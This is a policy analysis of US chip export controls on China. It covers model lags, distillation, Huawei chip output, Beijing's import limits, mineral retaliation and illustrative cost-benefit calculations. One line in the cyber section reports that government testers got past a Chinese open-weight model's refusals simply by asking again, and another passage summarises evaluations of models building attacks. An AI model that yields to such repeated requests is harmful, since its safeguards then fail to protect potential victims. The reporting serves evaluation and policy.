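A large shortage of chips should produce a fairly short lag even if compute matters a great deal. Suppose a model's ability rises by equal steps each time its developer multiplies its effective compute by the same factor. Effective compute is the compute itself times how much the developer's methods get out of it. Chris McGuire reports that leading training runs grow 4.2-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, which is an assumption, the leader's effective compute grows 12.6-fold. A rival with equally good methods but r times less compute then trails by

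ln r ÷ ln 12.6 years

For a 21-fold gap, that is about 14 months. A lag of six months corresponds to a gap of only about 3.5-fold.

Part of the difference arises because the 21-fold figure compares countries, while a single company trains each model. If five American companies share 100 units of compute equally and two Chinese companies share ten, each American company has 20 units and each Chinese company has five. The tenfold gap between the countries is then only a fourfold gap between companies. There are several competing explanations for the rest of the difference, with different consequences for policy.

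Compute may matter less than advocates of denial claim. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored over 20 points lower. So better methods can replace a lot of compute, and a later developer can also skip the leader's failed experiments.

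A cleaner test would compare small and large models that one developer trained at about the same time. Z.ai may soon provide one. It says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), matches models with two to three trillion. Its delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion. If GLM-5.5 is hardly better than GLM-5.4, the case for compute will look weaker.

The lag may also be short because Chinese developers copy what American compute has already produced. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation. If copying explains the short lag, the lag should grow when American companies block the copying, even if China's chip supply stays the same.

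There are early signs of this. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The new American rule on rented compute probably did not cause the original delay, since it had only just taken effect. But GLM-5.5 is four times as large as its predecessor, so it could also be late for ordinary technical reasons. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 and credits design changes.

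Chinese developers may also have more good chips than the official figures suggest, because they rent or smuggle them. The November rule can be used to test this too, because companies depend on foreign data centres to different degrees. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than other Chinese developers do. If rented chips have kept the lag short, Moonshot should now slow down more than DeepSeek or Z.ai. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute.

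Which kind of Chinese model release is late can help show whether the cause is lost access to distillation (training on another model's outputs) or to rented compute. Developers build a model's general abilities in a long "pretraining" run, then refine it for particular tasks in "post-training". Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mostly hurts post-training, and so delays updates to existing models in the near term. Losing rented compute mostly hurts the big pretraining runs behind a company's next flagship. If Chinese updates keep arriving on time during 2027 while flagships are delayed, lost compute is the more likely cause.

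Comparing each side's best model may miss most of the American advantage. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together would spend 7% of their compute on pretraining by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. If an American company has 100 units of compute and uses seven for pretraining, a Chinese company with ten units can match that run, but it then has three units left for post-training, experiments and customers, while the American company has 93.

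Qian reports that a shortage of compute leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas. The evidence that it also limits how many customers Chinese companies can serve is more mixed. A company that can't serve everyone would normally raise its prices, but Chinese models are cheap. AISI found that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model may need less compute per answer, or DeepSeek may be selling at a loss to gain users. Figures on how many users each company turns away and how much compute each experiment gets would be more informative than another ranking of models, but companies rarely publish them.

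These explanations can all be partly true, but each implies a different Δp. If compute matters little, a ban on chips prevents little. If copying closes the gap, a ban achieves little until American companies also stop the copying. If rented chips close it, better enforcement would make denial more effective than it has been so far. And if the shortage mainly limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve, denial is already working, but its effects will show in the pace of Chinese research and the spread of Chinese AI rather than in test scores. The delays of late 2026 fit copying and rented chips better than the view that compute hardly matters, although the evidence so far is a few weeks of reports from unnamed sources.

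### What a few months buy in cyberspace

The best evidence that a short lead can matter comes from cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen. The same month, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was only months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

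Axios also wrote in July that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its rank in tests of designing web pages. Five days later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. Kimi K3 did not turn any of the flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

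The testers also used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. So a lag of a few months can separate a model that finds a way in from one that can take over the machine. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which at most a handful of American models had done before. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even the American models may do worse against a well-protected target.

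The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many cyberattack requests, so a developer that trains on their answers would see few good examples. If this explanation is right, the American lead may be longest in the skills that companies block in their public models.

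AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining weak points each month, 66% of the original weak points remain after four months and 48% after seven. Three extra months of lead would therefore let them fix nearly a fifth of the original weak points, but the extra time doesn't help if they wait until the attacks begin.

This preparation time protects against more than the Chinese government. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, criminals and other states can also run the model and remove any safeguards it has, so delaying its release delays them too. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. A government with skilled hackers may gain less from such a model than a criminal group does, so much of the benefit of delay could have little to do with rivalry between states.

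### Whether frontier models matter in war

Many of the AI systems that armies use are small. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy wrongly treats an AI system's danger as proportional to the compute that went into it. Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models have, and run them on Nvidia boards with about a fourteenth of an H200's power. Someone in China has also assembled Zhousidun, a set of images for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A ban on frontier chips hardly affects either kind of work.

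Gupta and Reddie also think Washington never properly defined the military harm it wanted to prevent. That let it loosen the chip limits in 2025 without showing that any danger had passed. They would judge AI systems by their demonstrated capabilities, using regularly updated tests of data, methods and compute together. Such tests would better identify dangerous systems. But a chip control has to work before the rival trains its model, when there is nothing to test, so some forecast based on compute is hard to avoid.

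Their examples show that small models are useful in war, but large ones may be useful too. According to a translation of its report on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges that leading Chinese models can already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that their power consumption and slow responses have kept them from wide military use. A lead in frontier models would therefore matter more for work at headquarters than for drones. If a war over Taiwan depended mostly on cheap drones and target recognition, a ban on H200s would make little difference.

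### Growth, and AI that does AI research

Economic growth is a weaker reason for denial because most of the growth from AI doesn't depend on staying ahead. If AI adds $300 billion a year to American output, most of that gain would remain even if Chinese companies had equally good models. Parity would instead reduce the profit American companies make abroad. Suppose they make $100 billion a year in profit from selling AI to other countries and would lose a fifth of it to Chinese competitors at parity. Delaying parity by six months would save them $10 billion. The savings could be smaller, because buyers also care about price. According to Huxiu's translation, Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones and have attracted many users despite being behind.

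A gap in computing power could be worth much more if AI models begin to do most of the work of improving AI. The lag between release dates could then understate how fast the leader was pulling away. Suppose a rival is eight points behind on some index and both sides gain two points a month, so it trails by four months. Then the leader automates its research and starts to gain four points a month. After six months the leader is 20 points ahead. The rival has reached a level that the leader passed five months earlier, so the lag measured by release dates has grown by only a month. At its own pace, though, the rival would need ten months to reach the leader's present level.

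To detect this kind of breakaway, it therefore helps to track the gap in points as well as in months. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models was about seven points in the earlier estimate and eight in May 2026. That small increase is little evidence of a breakaway, though one could still begin later. A rival that can copy the leader's results or run the leader's published methods would also speed up, which would limit how far ahead the leader could get.

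### Time for caution, and whether a lead lasts

Dario Amodei wants the United States to use part of its lead to slow down and make AI safer. A lead is useful for this only if it can be large enough that the government would agree to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, asked people who favoured tighter controls how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer. She concludes that fear of losing to China doesn't depend much on the measured gap, because people who worry about it can always find another Chinese advantage, such as electricity or talent.

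If she is right, a longer lead may never produce extra caution, and L shouldn't include the value of safety work that nobody will do. The cyber benefit is more certain, because defenders can fix software during the lead without anyone deciding to be more cautious.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that short leads turn into lasting ones. He cites Stanford University figures showing that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He is arguing against giving up safety rules to race, but the point also applies to export controls. If China can do in six months whatever America can do today, then a government that restricts exports takes on a permanent economic cost to stay at most six months ahead.

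The percentages have the same weakness as the LiveBench figures, and American models were still months ahead in late 2026. A lead can last for years even though each ability spreads within months, as long as the leader keeps producing new ones. The leader gains a series of short periods in which it alone has some ability. The value of each period ends when the rival catches up, unless the leader has used it to achieve something permanent, such as repairing its critical software or, in the case Amodei fears, winning a war.

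### Why nobody has a defensible figure for L

No country has yet lost a lead in advanced AI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate L. Analysts can draw some comparisons with past technologies, but the loss may look enormous or small depending on which one they choose.

China might also reach parity in some abilities before others, such as in mathematics before cyberattacks. The harm from each would depend on what Beijing did with it and how well others had prepared. Analysts would have to guess at those political choices even if they could measure the models' abilities perfectly.

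The biggest difficulty is that very unlikely disasters can dominate the expected loss, L. Suppose parity has a 90% chance of costing $50 billion, a 9% chance of costing $1 trillion and a 1% chance of costing $50 trillion. L is then $635 billion, of which $500 billion comes from the last case. If the chance of a $50 trillion loss is instead 0.1%, and the chance of a $50 billion loss rises to 90.9%, L falls to about $185 billion, less than a third as much. We have no test or historical record that could show which of the two probabilities is right.

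An analyst could still price some parts of L, such as lost exports or the damage from a particular kind of cyberattack. Their sum would leave out the war or permanent loss of power that advocates of denial fear most. Adding a number for those outcomes would make the total look complete, but most of the total would then be the analyst's opinion.

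## How the rival responds

Beijing can respond to a chip ban in two ways. It can help Chinese companies make what they can no longer buy, which economists call domestic substitution. That lowers Δp and could make it negative. It can also retaliate by withholding goods that Americans need, which raises C. In both cases, the effects of denial include only what China does beyond what it would have done anyway.

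### What Chinese companies did after the 2007 rule

The best evidence on substitution predates the AI boom. In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to China. American companies needed a licence for listed goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Many couldn't tell which Chinese buyers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might be illegal.

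A draft of the rule covered 77 kinds of goods, but officials dropped 18 of them after public comments. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2013, comparing those that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with those that had imported dropped goods but no controlled ones. If research spending grew by 80% in the first group and 30% in the second, this method would attribute the difference of 50 percentage points to the rule. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as China's general growth.

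The rule led importers of controlled goods to buy 89.5% less of them from the United States and 55.4% less from the world as a whole, relative to the comparison companies, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. These importers also raised their research spending by 49.1%, filed 41.3% more patent applications and had 30.4% more active inventors. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and those on other subjects by 41.6%, which suggests that companies did more than copy the missing goods. Private companies accounted for most of the response.

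Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also responded. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, but that was an increase of only about 0.07 applications per company a year, from a base of roughly 0.02. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so some companies may have become suppliers because they had innovated.

The main result also has weaknesses. In choosing which 18 goods to drop, officials considered each good's military use, how much of it America exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere, so the companies that imported those goods may have differed from others in other ways. When Liu and colleagues compared only companies with similar size, growth and past research, patenting still rose clearly, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, so the 49.1% figure for research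 spending is less certain than the patent figures. Patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased, which makes it less likely that companies were just filing copies of foreign inventions.

The affected companies did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% compared with the other importers. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting productivity gains, and they do not claim that the controls were a mistake.

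### From more research to more chips

A company that loses a foreign component can often design another and have an existing factory make it. Replacements for Nvidia's chips, however, must be made in an advanced plant, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines for that plant. Extra research then produces more chips only if it relieves whatever is limiting production.

Suppose Chinese companies can design as many chips as anyone wants and make the silicon for 1.5 million a year, but can find only enough memory for 500,000. They can then finish only 500,000 chips a year, even if they do 49% more research on chip design. If the research instead raises the supply of memory by 49%, they can finish 745,000. But to raise it that much, engineers might first have to reinvent machines that took foreign toolmakers decades to develop.

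China is trying to develop its own chipmaking technology. Shanghai Micro Electronics claims that its scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* in Global Times, a state newspaper. But the new scanner the company displayed in November 2026 is a dry model, an older type than the immersion scanners that plants use for 7-nanometre chips. Huawei executive Richard Yu concedes that Chinese plants still lack extreme-ultraviolet scanners, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report in Kiến Thức. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but no outsider has verified that it is on course to do so.

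China could also respond more strongly to chip controls than it did to the 2007 rule. That rule affected only about 6% of China's imports from the United States. Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that Beijing may now be spending as much as $70 billion on its chip industry. So the 2007 study probably understates how hard China will try to replace American chips and overstates how much each extra dollar of research will achieve.

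### What China makes now

Chinese chipmakers sold many more AI chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite estimates from the research firm IDC that Huawei's AI chip shipments in China rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, while Nvidia's fell 44% to 678,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei had 28%, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7% and Cambricon with 5%.

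Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips, and Huawei's growth replaced at most half of that. Other suppliers made up the rest, and total shipments rose by roughly 5% to about two million. But IDC's figures count all chips equally, regardless of their power. Shipments of chips built for narrower tasks, such as running finished models, rose by almost 80%, while shipments of graphics processing units, which developers use most for training, fell by 26%. China therefore replaced the number of chips it lost more easily than their capacity to train models. IDC also did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones.

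In December 2025, Chris McGuire forecast that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026 in his central case, and two million in a deliberately high case. At the first-half pace in these estimates, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million, slightly more than his central case. McGuire calculated that output on that scale would give Huawei less than 3% of Nvidia's compute, falling to 1% in 2027. But shipments may exceed what Chinese plants can make, because Huawei may still be using up the nearly three million pieces of silicon that TSMC illicitly made for its AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

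Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report by ServerNews. He published no sales figures, and IDC ranked Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, though Huawei could have overtaken it since. Xu also said that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones and that the company can't yet meet demand even in China. It therefore has no plans for large exports, which makes it less likely that Huawei will soon take customers from American companies in other countries.

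McGuire did not expect Huawei to make a chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960, which Huawei had planned for the end of 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has since brought the training version forward by three quarters. If the chip arrives in early 2027 in large numbers, McGuire's forecast will have been too pessimistic about Huawei's designs. But Huawei admits it is short of manufacturing capacity, which makes large numbers doubtful.

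Much of that capacity belongs to SMIC, whose revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier. These results show strong demand but are weak evidence about AI processors, because the faster-than-expected growth that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun cited was in power, memory and controller chips that go into AI equipment.

SMIC's advanced lines also have to serve many customers. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article by an outside contributor, claims that Huawei has taken 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon 11%, with about 15 Chinese chip companies competing for space. These figures are uncertain, but as long as the lines are full, a subsidy to one chip designer mostly takes production from another, and total output grows only when SMIC adds machines or gets more working chips from each wafer.

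Memory is harder to assess. IDC estimates that Huawei shipped more AI chips in the first half of 2025 than SemiAnalysis expected its memory supply to allow for the whole year. Huawei may have had more memory in stock than SemiAnalysis thought, or IDC may have counted simpler chips that don't need the fastest kind. Neither the shipments nor SMIC's results show how much of the fastest memory Chinese companies now make. Zhao expects the supply of memory for AI to fall short of demand until about the middle of 2028.

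### How Beijing limited purchases

American chips can slow this growth only if Chinese companies are free to buy them, and Beijing has repeatedly obstructed such purchases since 2025.

In July 2025, Washington agreed to license the H20 again. That same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden features that might let outsiders monitor it or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. Wang and Delach think the accusation alone was enough to discourage buyers in sensitive fields. Two months later, Beijing told companies not to buy any Nvidia products.

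Beijing was less strict about the stronger H200. Early in 2026 it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 of them, but the companies didn't place the orders. It also considered making buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. In July, officials told leading AI companies that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

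The first deliveries arrived in August under import licences that officials granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips later that month. It gave no public reason, according to Financial Express, so Beijing's limits are a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

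The companies themselves still wanted Nvidia's products. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker workstation card that American rules allow, for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Those orders probably exaggerate demand, because Nvidia had warned that buyers might receive only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, which gave them a reason to ask for more. The server price is better evidence of demand because buyers have to pay it.

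The low sales of H200s in 2026 show that Beijing was willing to leave Chinese companies short of chips, not that they had enough. CNA reports that officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running finished models, which weaker chips can do. Huawei therefore kept the customers it could serve while Nvidia supplied those it couldn't, so American sales did little to hold Huawei back.

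After refusing the H20, Beijing also limited the better H200, which is hard to reconcile with McGuire's view that it refused the H20 to get better chips. Beijing could still have been holding out for Blackwells, but a desire to protect Chinese chipmakers fits the events of 2026 better.

### The argument inside China

Wang and Delach reviewed what Chinese state media and commentators close to policymakers wrote about buying the H200. Nobody in this debate denied that China was short of good chips. In July 2025 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chips available to Chinese buyers could not meet the needs of trillion-parameter models. Supporters of buying the H200 argued that companies without better chips would train models more slowly, serve fewer customers, and fall further behind American companies.

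Opponents' main worry was that Washington could stop sales again at any time. Its sudden ban on the H20 in April 2025 had stranded companies that had built their systems around that chip. In December the newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary relaxation could not restore trust. Huawei's Eric Xu similarly tells customers that his company's chips are weaker but their supply is guaranteed.

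Commentators in Beijing also feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed experience, and that programmers would become more dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. American supporters of selling chips to China hope for these same effects. That agreement is a good reason to expect Beijing to keep limiting chip sales, although both sides may have overestimated how large the effects would be.

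CUDA's hold may already be weakening. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, says that leading AI developers depend on CUDA much less than they did two years ago, according to ServerNews. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has published tools that help other developers use them.

State media may exaggerate how united Chinese opinion is, because they print what officials want companies to hear. The companies' own orders suggest that many would rather buy from American suppliers. Still, the debate does show that the official case for self-reliance rests heavily on the risk of another American ban. Washington can't remove that risk by granting another licence, because any later administration could cancel the licence.

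### How much of China's growth denial causes

Denial probably causes some of the growth of China's chip industry, because Beijing adopted some of its own import restrictions in response to it. ServerNews reports that officials began urgently pushing companies towards Chinese chips after the H20 ban. If Washington had never restricted chip exports, Beijing might have let its companies keep buying American chips for years, even while it subsidised Huawei.

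In a hypothetical example, China would make 100 units of compute in 2030 if the United States had never denied it chips, 130 if denial continues, and 125 if the United States had lifted the ban in 2026. Denial would therefore add 30 units to China's production, but lifting it in 2026 would prevent only five of them. Critics who call the 2022 controls a mistake may be right that they increased China's production, but that doesn't justify selling chips now. An advocate of denial who points out that sales would no longer slow Huawei hasn't shown that the controls never sped it up.

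The growth in chip production that denial causes must also be weighed against the imports it prevents. A deliberately generous estimate would assume that chip output rose by the same 49% as research spending did after 2007. On that assumption, Huawei, which ships about 1.14 million chips a year, would ship about 770,000 without denial, so denial would have added roughly 380,000. McGuire considered a scenario in which the United States sold China three million H200s in a year. By the Institute for Progress's rating, those would match about four million of Huawei's 910C chips. Denial would therefore keep about ten times as much compute from China as it caused China to make.

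But Beijing would not have let in three million chips, and its limits reduce both the compute that denial withholds and the Huawei production that denial provokes. If Beijing admitted only 200,000, they would match about 260,000 of Huawei's chips. That is fewer than the 380,000 in the estimate, but it doesn't mean that denial gave China more compute than it withheld, because 200,000 imports could not have displaced 380,000 Huawei sales. With so few imports, Huawei would have had most of the Chinese market under either policy.

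The balance can change over time, because ending sales cuts off imports right away, while a stronger Chinese chip industry keeps growing. Suppose China makes 50 units of compute this year and would import another 100 a year if it could, and that its production grows by 40% a year with imports and 60% without them.

| Compute China gets each year | With imports | Under denial |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 150 | 50 |
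| After two years | 198 | 128 |
| After three years | 237 | 205 |
| After four years | 292 | 328 |

After four years, denial gives China more new compute than sales would have. If controls on chipmaking machines held the growth rate under denial to 45%, reaching that point would take seven years. Nobody knows the true growth rates, and sales would probably grow too, which would delay it further. But the example shows why supporters of denial care so much about machines. Without effective controls on them, a ban on chips gains time but leaves the rival stronger later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the strategic loss is more likely in the next few years or in the 2030s.

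### How China retaliated with minerals

In December 2024, the same month the United States imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

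Rare earths, which manufacturers use in powerful magnets, gave Beijing more leverage. China imposed controls on seven of them in April 2025, after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs. China accounts for 91% of rare-earth refining and 94% of magnet production worldwide, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), which gives no source for the figures.

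The next round began with the American "affiliates rule" of September 2025. Until then, a Chinese company on a restricted list could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed companies own at least half of, even indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another would fall under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. Exporters would have to investigate who owns each customer instead of just checking its name.

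In October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*.

Both sides extended their one-year suspensions rather than let the measures return. On 9 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension until 10 January 2027 but left the rule itself unchanged, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The same day, China extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November, China also extended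 the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban until 27 January.

China still prohibits sales of dual-use goods to the American military, and other exports of these minerals still need licences. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who calls the latest extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told VOA that the extension suspended some restrictions on the United States without ending China's system of export controls. The truce was already under strain the day after China's announcement, when Washington said it planned a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

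The dispute has causes other than AI chip controls. Only the minerals ban of December 2024 directly followed new chip controls. The rare-earth controls of April 2025 followed tariffs, and the October controls followed a rule that affects exports of every kind. C should include the cost of retaliation that chip denial provokes, but not the costs of a wider trade war that would have happened anyway.

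### When a threat is worth carrying out

A threat to retaliate works only if the other side believes it. That depends on whether the country making the threat would still want to carry it out once the other side had ignored it.

Suppose the United States is considering a control worth 5 to it that would cost China 10. China threatens to retaliate by stopping sales of rare earths, which would cost China 3 in lost sales and the United States 12 unless it withdrew the control. Once China has retaliated, the United States loses 7 if it keeps the control (5 − 12) and nothing if it withdraws it in time, so it withdraws. China's threat is credible because retaliating costs it 3, while doing nothing would cost it 10. An American government that foresaw this would not impose the control.

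Now suppose American companies have stockpiled rare earths, so that losing Chinese supplies would cost the United States only 2. It would then keep the control and still gain 3 overall. China would lose 13 by retaliating and 10 by accepting the control, so it would not retaliate. The stockpiles therefore make a shortage both less harmful and less likely.

China can rarely be sure how the United States will react to retaliation. If q is the chance that the United States backs down, retaliation saves China 10q on average and costs it 3, so it is worthwhile when q is above 30%. The US decision to suspend the affiliates rule in 2025 probably led China to expect a higher q next time.

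The same reasoning applies to American threats. Washington can threaten to bring back the affiliates rule in January 2027, but Beijing has little reason to believe it unless Americans could bear the loss of rare earths that might follow. Beijing, in turn, can credibly threaten to stop rare-earth exports only if it could bear the rule and whatever else Washington might add. When both sides would be badly hurt, each prefers to extend the truce. Short extensions also keep each side's threat available while they negotiate.

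Using either weapon makes it less effective later. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Alfaro and others of what happened after China cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010. Other countries developed new supplies, and industries that relied on rare earths innovated more. Chinese companies responded in much the same way to the American rule of 2007. China's share of refining suggests that American companies are far from catching up, although President Trump claimed in November 2026 that the United States would do so within ten months. Until it does, China can probably bear a cut-off of rare earths better than the United States can.

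The real governments also have reasons to act that these scores leave out. A government may carry out a threat at a loss so that others believe its next threat, or because backing down would embarrass it at home.

Beijing's reaction to the American rule on rented compute shows how hard it is to interpret threats of retaliation. It threatened countermeasures two days before the rule took effect on 19 November, then extended its minerals suspension five days afterwards. It may have thought that Washington would not give way, or that a trade deal was worth more than retaliating against one rule. It may also have been waiting for the January deadlines. One week without retaliation doesn't show that the United States can tighten chip controls without provoking it.

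Models of export controls usually count retaliation as an economic loss to the country that imposed them. In 2025, retaliation also led the United States to give up part of its denial policy. By January 2027 the affiliates rule will have been out of force for 14 months, during which subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies could keep buying many American goods. This loss reduces Δp, which is on the other side of the inequality from the economic losses. Washington gave up the control to end a mineral shortage, so an estimate that includes both the full harm from the shortage and the full benefit of the control describes an outcome that did not happen.

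## A worked calculation

Nobody has reliable figures for Δp, L or C, but invented ones can show which of the three variables matter most. Every result in this example is illustrative, as is every number not attributed to a named source.

### How much denial has to achieve

Suppose L, the loss if China reaches parity or moves ahead, is $5 trillion, about a sixth of a year's American output. Suppose also that denial lasts six years and costs American companies $50 billion in sales a year, which is Jensen Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese AI chip market. If all of that revenue counts as a cost, C is $300 billion. Denial then breaks even if it lowers the probability of the strategic loss by C/L, or 6 percentage points, for example from 20% to 14%.

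Subtracting production costs, about a quarter of the price, leaves a loss of $225 billion. If other customers buy 78% of the chips that China would have bought, the loss falls to $50 billion.

Retaliation pushes C up again. A 20% chance of Chinese measures that cost the United States $200 billion adds an expected $40 billion.

| Illustrative case | C | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue counts as a loss | $300 billion | 6% |
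| Nvidia saves production costs but finds no other buyers | $225 billion | 4.5% |
| Other customers buy 78% of the chips | $50 billion | 1% |
| The same, with a 20% chance of retaliation | $90 billion | 1.8% |

Someone who thinks denial lowers the risk by two points would support it in the last two cases and oppose it in the first two. So far Δp has been treated as a single positive number, but that assumption may be wrong.

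### How timing can change the sign

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, argues in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that whether the controls are worth their cost depends mainly on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. ICLE considers them worthwhile if that happens within two or three years, because China will then be short of chips when they matter most. If it takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and the controls will have sped up that process. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom ICLE quotes, expects China to win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term".

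ICLE also warns that denying China access to chips might make an invasion of Taiwan more likely. China would lose less from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories if it could no longer buy their chips or could make its own, while the United States would still depend on those factories. The risk grows as China's own chip industry improves.

To put this into numbers, call AI "decisive" if the country that has it first gains a lasting strategic advantage. Suppose that denial lowers the risk of a strategic loss by two points if decisive AI arrives within six years, and raises it by two points if decisive AI arrives later. If q is the probability that it arrives within six years, then, in percentage points,

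Δp = 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2

Suppose also that decisive AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance h of arriving each year. The chance of getting through six years without it is (1 − h) multiplied by itself six times, so

q = 1 − (1 − h)⁶

Suppose C is $50 billion. With a 25% chance each year, q is 82% and Δp is +1.3 points, so denial brings a net gain of about $14 billion. With a 5% chance, q is 26% and Δp is −0.9 points, so denial brings a net loss of about $97 billion.

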